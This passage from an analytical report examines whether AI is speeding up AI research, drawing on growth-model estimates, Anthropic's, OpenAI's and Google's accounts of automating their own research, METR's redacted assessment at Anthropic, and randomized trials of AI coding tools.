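Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raises the range to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the supply of chips was also growing in the past. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range includes everything from a clear fade to a rapid explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for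 three areas of AI research.

All of this is about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's loop, with people still in it, is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = r × (research effort gained from better models) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

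The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first, r, compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research inputs. The estimate sets r at 1 because both had roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. The estimate has no value for this. The third is how much the ECI score rises with effective compute. Each doubling adds about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. The second number would therefore have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

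Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If that is right, and the effect was close to zero at the start, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", but that it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

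Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, are even more cautious in a July note for METR (2026), the non-profit research group where both work. They call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam claims in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with a little under two times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He still expects very rapid progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons as follows: AI can still automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money.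 Naam also saw no acceleration in AI progress as of September 2026, though METR has since reported one at Anthropic.

| Estimate | Question | Data | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | How large is r if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips? | Efficiency gains and researcher numbers in several fields | Researchers can find ways around most shortages of compute | About 0.5 to 2; an explosion needs more than 1 |
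| Whitfill and Wu | Can research labour replace compute? | Pay, staff and compute at four companies, 2014–2024 | Research always uses a third as much compute as training | 2.58 or −0.10; an explosion almost certainly needs at least 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Does the present loop sustain itself? | Published growth rates, ECI scores and a staff survey | Software efficiency and research inputs grow equally fast | About 9% more research per ECI point; the threshold is 15% |
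| Naam | Does the present loop sustain itself? | Measured AI progress and OpenAI's figures on automation | Returns to research keep diminishing | The loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, and nearly all the estimates rely on Epoch AI's data.

### Where the estimates part ways

The assumed pace of software progress can by itself change whether the loop is predicted to speed up or fade. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain per year, but also list a tenfold estimate for all of model development. If only that figure changed, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7% per point, which the loop would already have passed. With Gundlach's 2.5-fold figure, the threshold would rise to about 18%. The tenfold estimate may be too high, or research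 effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much effort that represents.

The speed-up in research from better models matters just as much, and it is the most uncertain link according to METR's note. A fourfold speed-up over the 16 points leaves the loop a little short of the threshold. If the true speed-up was only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, the same formula gives a gap of five to ten times, as large as Naam's. This lower range is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent jump, because early coding tools may have contributed little and the latest models a great deal.

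People disagree less about whether ideas are getting harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that they probably are, and that this makes an explosion less likely. But the loop can still speed up. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so the next doubling takes less time. Skeptics need to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, or that something other than labour is in short supply.

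The supply of chips won't stay fixed either. Better AI brings in revenue and investment to buy more chips, and these allow more experiments and larger models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this route out of their main calculation because it works more slowly, but it could accelerate AI progress even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. This route could also run into limits. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and investors may eventually refuse to pay for ever larger ones.

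*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that companies should measure some of this directly. For example, an AI company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its research teams get, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this useful but expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

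## How much of their own AI research do companies say AI now does?

Whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself depends on how much research effort AI adds, and only the companies have the records to measure that. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal from those records since June 2026, and Google has published less. The companies report that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and can finish many research tasks that would take a person hours, but that people still choose the goals and often have to step in.

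### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase that May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

This figure is cautious as a count of lines because it covers only production code that Anthropic's records can trace to Claude. Some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than from people. Anthropic's leaders have said the share is 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

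The share of code that Claude writes is a much weaker measure of research, because a line of code represents less human work in 2026 than it did in 2024. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 are still more than her entire daily output in 2024. She probably isn't typing more than she used to, so much of the remainder must be machine-made as well.

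Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

Even a perfect measure of code would not measure the speed of research, because the rest of the work still limits the pace (Amdahl's law). The extra code can also create new delays. At Anthropic, people produce code with Claude's help faster than they can review it.

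Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, faster execution matters a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose a research direction. But this kind of progress also requires experiments, and faster coding doesn't provide the chips to run them.

### Faster training code and better judgement

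Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as an algorithm-discovery system does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

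Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Gemini's training code left far less room, which is partly why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut training time by only 1%. Comparing Claude models on the same task is more informative, and gives good evidence that Claude has become much better at improving code when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method.

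Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real research session, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

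However, the researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the second test gives no reason to think it is better than a researcher's.

In a longer experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size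 Anthropic sells.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, where AI has no part in the work. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude had reached AL5.

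One case from Anthropic's June report would probably count as AL4. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Such cases are still the minority. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so nearly two-thirds of the total was at AL3 itself, where people still direct the work closely.

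Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Work that leaves little trace in the records, such as a conversation that leads researchers to drop a bad idea, is also easy to miss.

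If the ratings are consistently too generous, the 26% is too high, but the upward trend can still be real. A bigger problem is that so much of the work falls just below the boundary between "large parts" of a task and "most" of it. A slightly looser reading of that boundary could add many percentage points to the share that Claude "leads". This is unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1%, but it makes the exact figure unreliable.

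### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision.

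The intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but the intern can't yet do several days of work alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If many of those were failures, the true success rates are lower.

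OpenAI published new figures in November, using an updated method. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they can delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve.

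Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The last figure is a success rate on tasks, while Anthropic's 80% is a share of merged code. The two are compatible because an agent can write nearly all of a program and still need someone to point out its mistakes.

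OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, which bears more directly on algorithm discovery. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

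These recollections come from a few people, who may not remember exactly where an idea came from and have some reason to credit themselves. But they describe a change within a few months in the part of the work that had seemed most secure. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

In October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But the models' rate of improvement has not risen nearly as much. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's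 own estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

That is 17% faster, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so this small difference may not be real. The work of the summer's agents may also take months to show up in a finished model. Still, OpenAI doesn't treat its usage figures as a measure of progress, and said in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with usage.

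### Flat or doubling?

Ramez Naam, who doubts that the loop is close to sustaining itself, sees much less improvement in OpenAI's data. In the September figures, agents succeeded without help on only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the success rate was lower, at 80%, for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July's results were close to the average for January to July. Steady improvement would have put July clearly above that average.

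OpenAI says that success rates generally rose over the same months. Both descriptions can be right, because agents can get better at long tasks, or at tasks with some human help, while the length of task they can do alone with 80% reliability hardly changes. Similarly, in the November data, unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, yet Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the task length for 80% reliability at only 16 minutes, even after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI had changed its method in the meantime, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 15 minutes.

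Extrapolating from METR's benchmark tasks, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that predates Astra, to reach 80% success on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as in these figures. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to infer from a benchmark what agents can do inside a company.

Whether 80% is the right standard depends on how easily failures can be detected. Naam points out that autonomous self-improvement would require AI to complete many tasks in a row. If each step works 80% of the time and nobody catches the failures, a chain of ten steps works only about 11% of the time. But where an automatic test catches failures, the agent can try again. An agent with a 46% success rate would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 84% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since an agent that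 misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. Low reliability is therefore a much smaller obstacle to speeding up code, which can be tested automatically, than to choosing and interpreting experiments.

### Google's two accounts

Google has published less about its own research. Its figures for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced at the end of September 2026, include a chart like OpenAI's that shows success by task length. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks about nine minutes long. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. It is also a poor basis for ranking Google against OpenAI, because their tasks and methods differ.

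Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a more enthusiastic account in a Financial Times interview published on 30 November. According to Mint, he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with speeding up Gemini's development and improving its performance. He gave no figure for the effect, so people outside Google cannot tell whether he meant only that AI now helps build the next model, which would fit the safety report, or whether the work has accelerated since that assessment.

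### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The two accounts also had different audiences. Kavukcuoglu spoke while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and while investors were worried about Alphabet's plan to spend around $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. In a safety report, a finding of rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about whether Google needed stricter safeguards. Each statement suited Google's interests, but that doesn't prove either was slanted.

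Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it has an unusually direct reason to advertise how much of its code Claude writes. The Hindustan Times article links the company's expected stock-market value to what programmers will pay for Claude. Impressive figures can also attract researchers who want to work where progress is fastest. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. The June report, which also argued for having the option of a global slowdown, came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. A slowdown could help a market leader keep its lead, though the Hindustan Times article describes Anthropic's leaders as sincere.

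Companies also have reasons to play the figures down. High automation could push a company over a threshold in its own safety policy or give lawmakers a reason to intervene. Detailed results would also show rivals which uses of AI are worth copying. OpenAI says it balances openness against protecting security and proprietary information, so it may have the most reason to withhold the most useful numbers.

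Figures are more credible when they don't serve the company's interest in the context where it published them. Just after declaring its research intern a success, OpenAI disclosed how often people had to step in, and Anthropic volunteered that its models usually did worse than researchers who were already on a good track. Naam complains that Anthropic still releases less detail than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's 26% figure harder to check than OpenAI's success rates.

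## What have outsiders found about the speed-up?

The most direct outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let the non-profit group examine its internal records for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version, so readers can check only part of the argument.

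### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it going further. Their time added up to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

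Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become over the years. METR also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, under an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's list of this material and notes that Anthropic held back information in a few cases.

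METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that its models are improving quickly. But the finding also brought the company close to a threshold in its own safety policy.

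### From one year's progress to two

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

Anthropic reported an acceleration factor of 1.7 in the technical documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it adds data from newer models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

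The later internal models kept up the faster pace, so a single large jump no longer explains the speed-up. As thezvi notes, one can argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was such a jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace. A single jump would raise the average for the year without making the next year any faster. People with access only to public models, such as Ramez Naam, could not have seen in September that the internal models had kept up the faster pace.

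METR's overall judgement is less precise than the 1.9 figure. It thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its team disagreed about how to read the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project settled on about a doubling.

METR had reasons to expect a lower figure. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on adding compute, so it thought a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. People who started out doubtful changed their minds after seeing the data, which is some evidence for a larger speed-up, especially since the rest of us can't see most of what convinced them.

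### Why METR gives most of the credit to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Models usually get better when a company trains them with more compute, but Anthropic was already adding compute during the earlier period, so compute could explain the speed-up only if its growth had also sped up. METR could compare the two periods because it had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of the company's work.

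Other causes, such as a new training method or better researchers, could also explain part of the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If that guess is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. There is a precedent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several possible growth curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can invent a method like that with little help from AI, and it will still speed up progress.

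In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about an Anthropic staff survey in May.

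Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon contribute more. So the doubling, if real, came from assisted self-improvement.

METR found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding still bears on Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of whether research labour can replace compute. If extra labour achieved nothing without extra experiments, AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling unless the number of experiments had also multiplied. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves open how much more compute Anthropic used for experiments.

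### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

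The public can see the benchmark result behind the doubling. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, says the redactions removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and thezvi says they also removed its analysis of the bottlenecks. These missing parts matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue, because it would be much less likely to continue if it came from a one-off improvement in training.

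Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In a longer explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

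This concern is reasonable, because if one way of using AI agents had proved especially productive, a detailed account of it would help every competitor. But the redactions that protect the public from a faster race probably also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were needed for safety. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

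Publishing all the evidence would not have settled everything either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together.

### How firm is the doubling?

The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmark scores. The low end would leave very little speed-up to explain, while the high end would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of its earlier progress in one. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower because it assumes the main method is right.

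The most worrying alternative, which includes models from all developers, gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

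The acceleration factor is a ratio, so it depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was a quarter higher than its scores suggest, the same recent progress would be only about 1.5 times the earlier rate (1.9/1.25). METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

Another concern is the kind of task that AECI measures. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. Algorithm-discovery systems also do best on well-specified tasks. A company could double its progress on these tasks while its models improved no faster than before at deciding what to research.

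The estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and METR notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. AI may speed up progress further as it takes over more research tasks.

Dean Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence that AI is helping to build better AI, but he objects in Hyperdimensional that training compute isn't the only compute that matters. AI agents use inference compute, the computing power for running finished models, to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Every frontier developer has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

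This doesn't contradict METR's explanation, because running more agents is how AI does more research. But it does affect how long the acceleration can last. If Anthropic doubled its pace mainly by running far more agents, it may have to keep buying chips to maintain that pace. It could probably afford to for a while. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But an acceleration funded this way would depend on the slower loop through customers and investors, rather than one that runs on a fixed set of chips.

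David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity, also doubted the result. Ball summarises the objections as a lack of empirical rigour, due in large part to the redactions, and Anthropic's spending on compute growing even faster than its models' capabilities. It is hard to dispute that the public report lacks rigour. The point about spending is a weaker objection to the acceleration itself, because compute could account for most of Anthropic's progress in both periods and still not explain why progress sped up.

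### How much faster must the researchers be?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the doubling is more dramatic than it sounds, because AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For total progress to double from two units a year to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their earlier pace. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

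Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so with compute fixed, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling the rate would then take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much.

She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace. This brings her to a rough figure of ten. She means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, not that each has the output of a ten-person team, whose members would get in each other's way.

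Cotra points out that this closely fits the staff's own estimate of 12. The match is weak confirmation, because her steps allow any figure from four upwards and METR gives the staff's figure almost no weight. Her calculation also starts from the doubling, so it can't confirm that the doubling happened. If the true acceleration was 1.4 times, algorithms in the same example would need to contribute 1.8 units a year, and labour would need to rise a little over threefold before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

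In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra believes it already has. She describes the definition as requiring progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's rate over about a year and a half. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate at some other time before AI began to help, the threshold is higher than METR's comparison suggests.

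She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly ideas run out, which is also the unknown in the growth model. One year at one company is limited evidence.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reached a much lower estimate of the researchers' speed-up in mid-2026, from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. His calculation needs only that figure and the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, which he puts at half. In its simplest form it is

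speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The exponent is the share of time spent coding. The estimate is cautious in one respect because it assumes AI gives no help with the half of the job that isn't coding.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. In reality they might switch to other work once AI makes coding quick, or code more because it has become so productive. Which they do depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and everything else. Remarkably, it makes little difference to the answer:

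| How easily coding replaces other work (σ) | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers have moved most of their time to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster for them to produce so much code. In the last row, they code nearly all day, so AI needs to make coding only about five times faster. These differences in coding time and speed nearly cancel because the reported increase in output, a factor of 8, happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), where the formula is least sensitive to σ.

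AI may write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job, which would inflate the estimated speed-up. In METR's early trial of AI tools, described below, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code (range 1.2 to 2.6) for tasks on which they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI also helps less with important code than with minor code, researchers would then be only about twice as fast.

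Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that displays all the dependencies in a project. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because doing so has become fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by another person.

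Even if researchers worked 2.5 times as fast, research would speed up by less, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.5-fold speed-up of researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers. If we assume, as in the example above, that algorithms account for half of all progress, models would improve about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

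Cotra's figure is higher than Greenblatt's 3.5 mainly because she asks what it takes to double the rate at which models improve, rather than the speed of research, and because she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's data are also from the spring, before Anthropic had trained the newest internal models, and cover only help with coding. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, but only if AI became much more helpful to Anthropic's researchers between spring and autumn.

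### Trials with and without AI

The straightforward way to measure AI's effect is to have people do some tasks with it and others without. METR (2026) describes two such trials with experienced programmers who maintain open-source software. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and compared how long the tasks took.

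In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This mistake is one of the best reasons to distrust the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff, who have far better tools but judge their own speed in the same way.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The developers completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

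METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight 10-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 10%, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI shortens to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

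METR probably made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. It was also hard to tell how many hours a task took, because developers who start an AI agent on one task often work on something else while they wait. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger.

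METR has considered running short, intensive trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. In the meantime it has gone back to surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if much of the extra work goes into less important tasks. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown among a different group.

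The trials don't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic. The developers in them used tools that anyone can buy, mostly a year or more before the assessment ended, whereas Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and can run many agents at once. But the trials do show that people's sense of how fast they are working is a poor guide to their actual speed.

### Counting public discoveries

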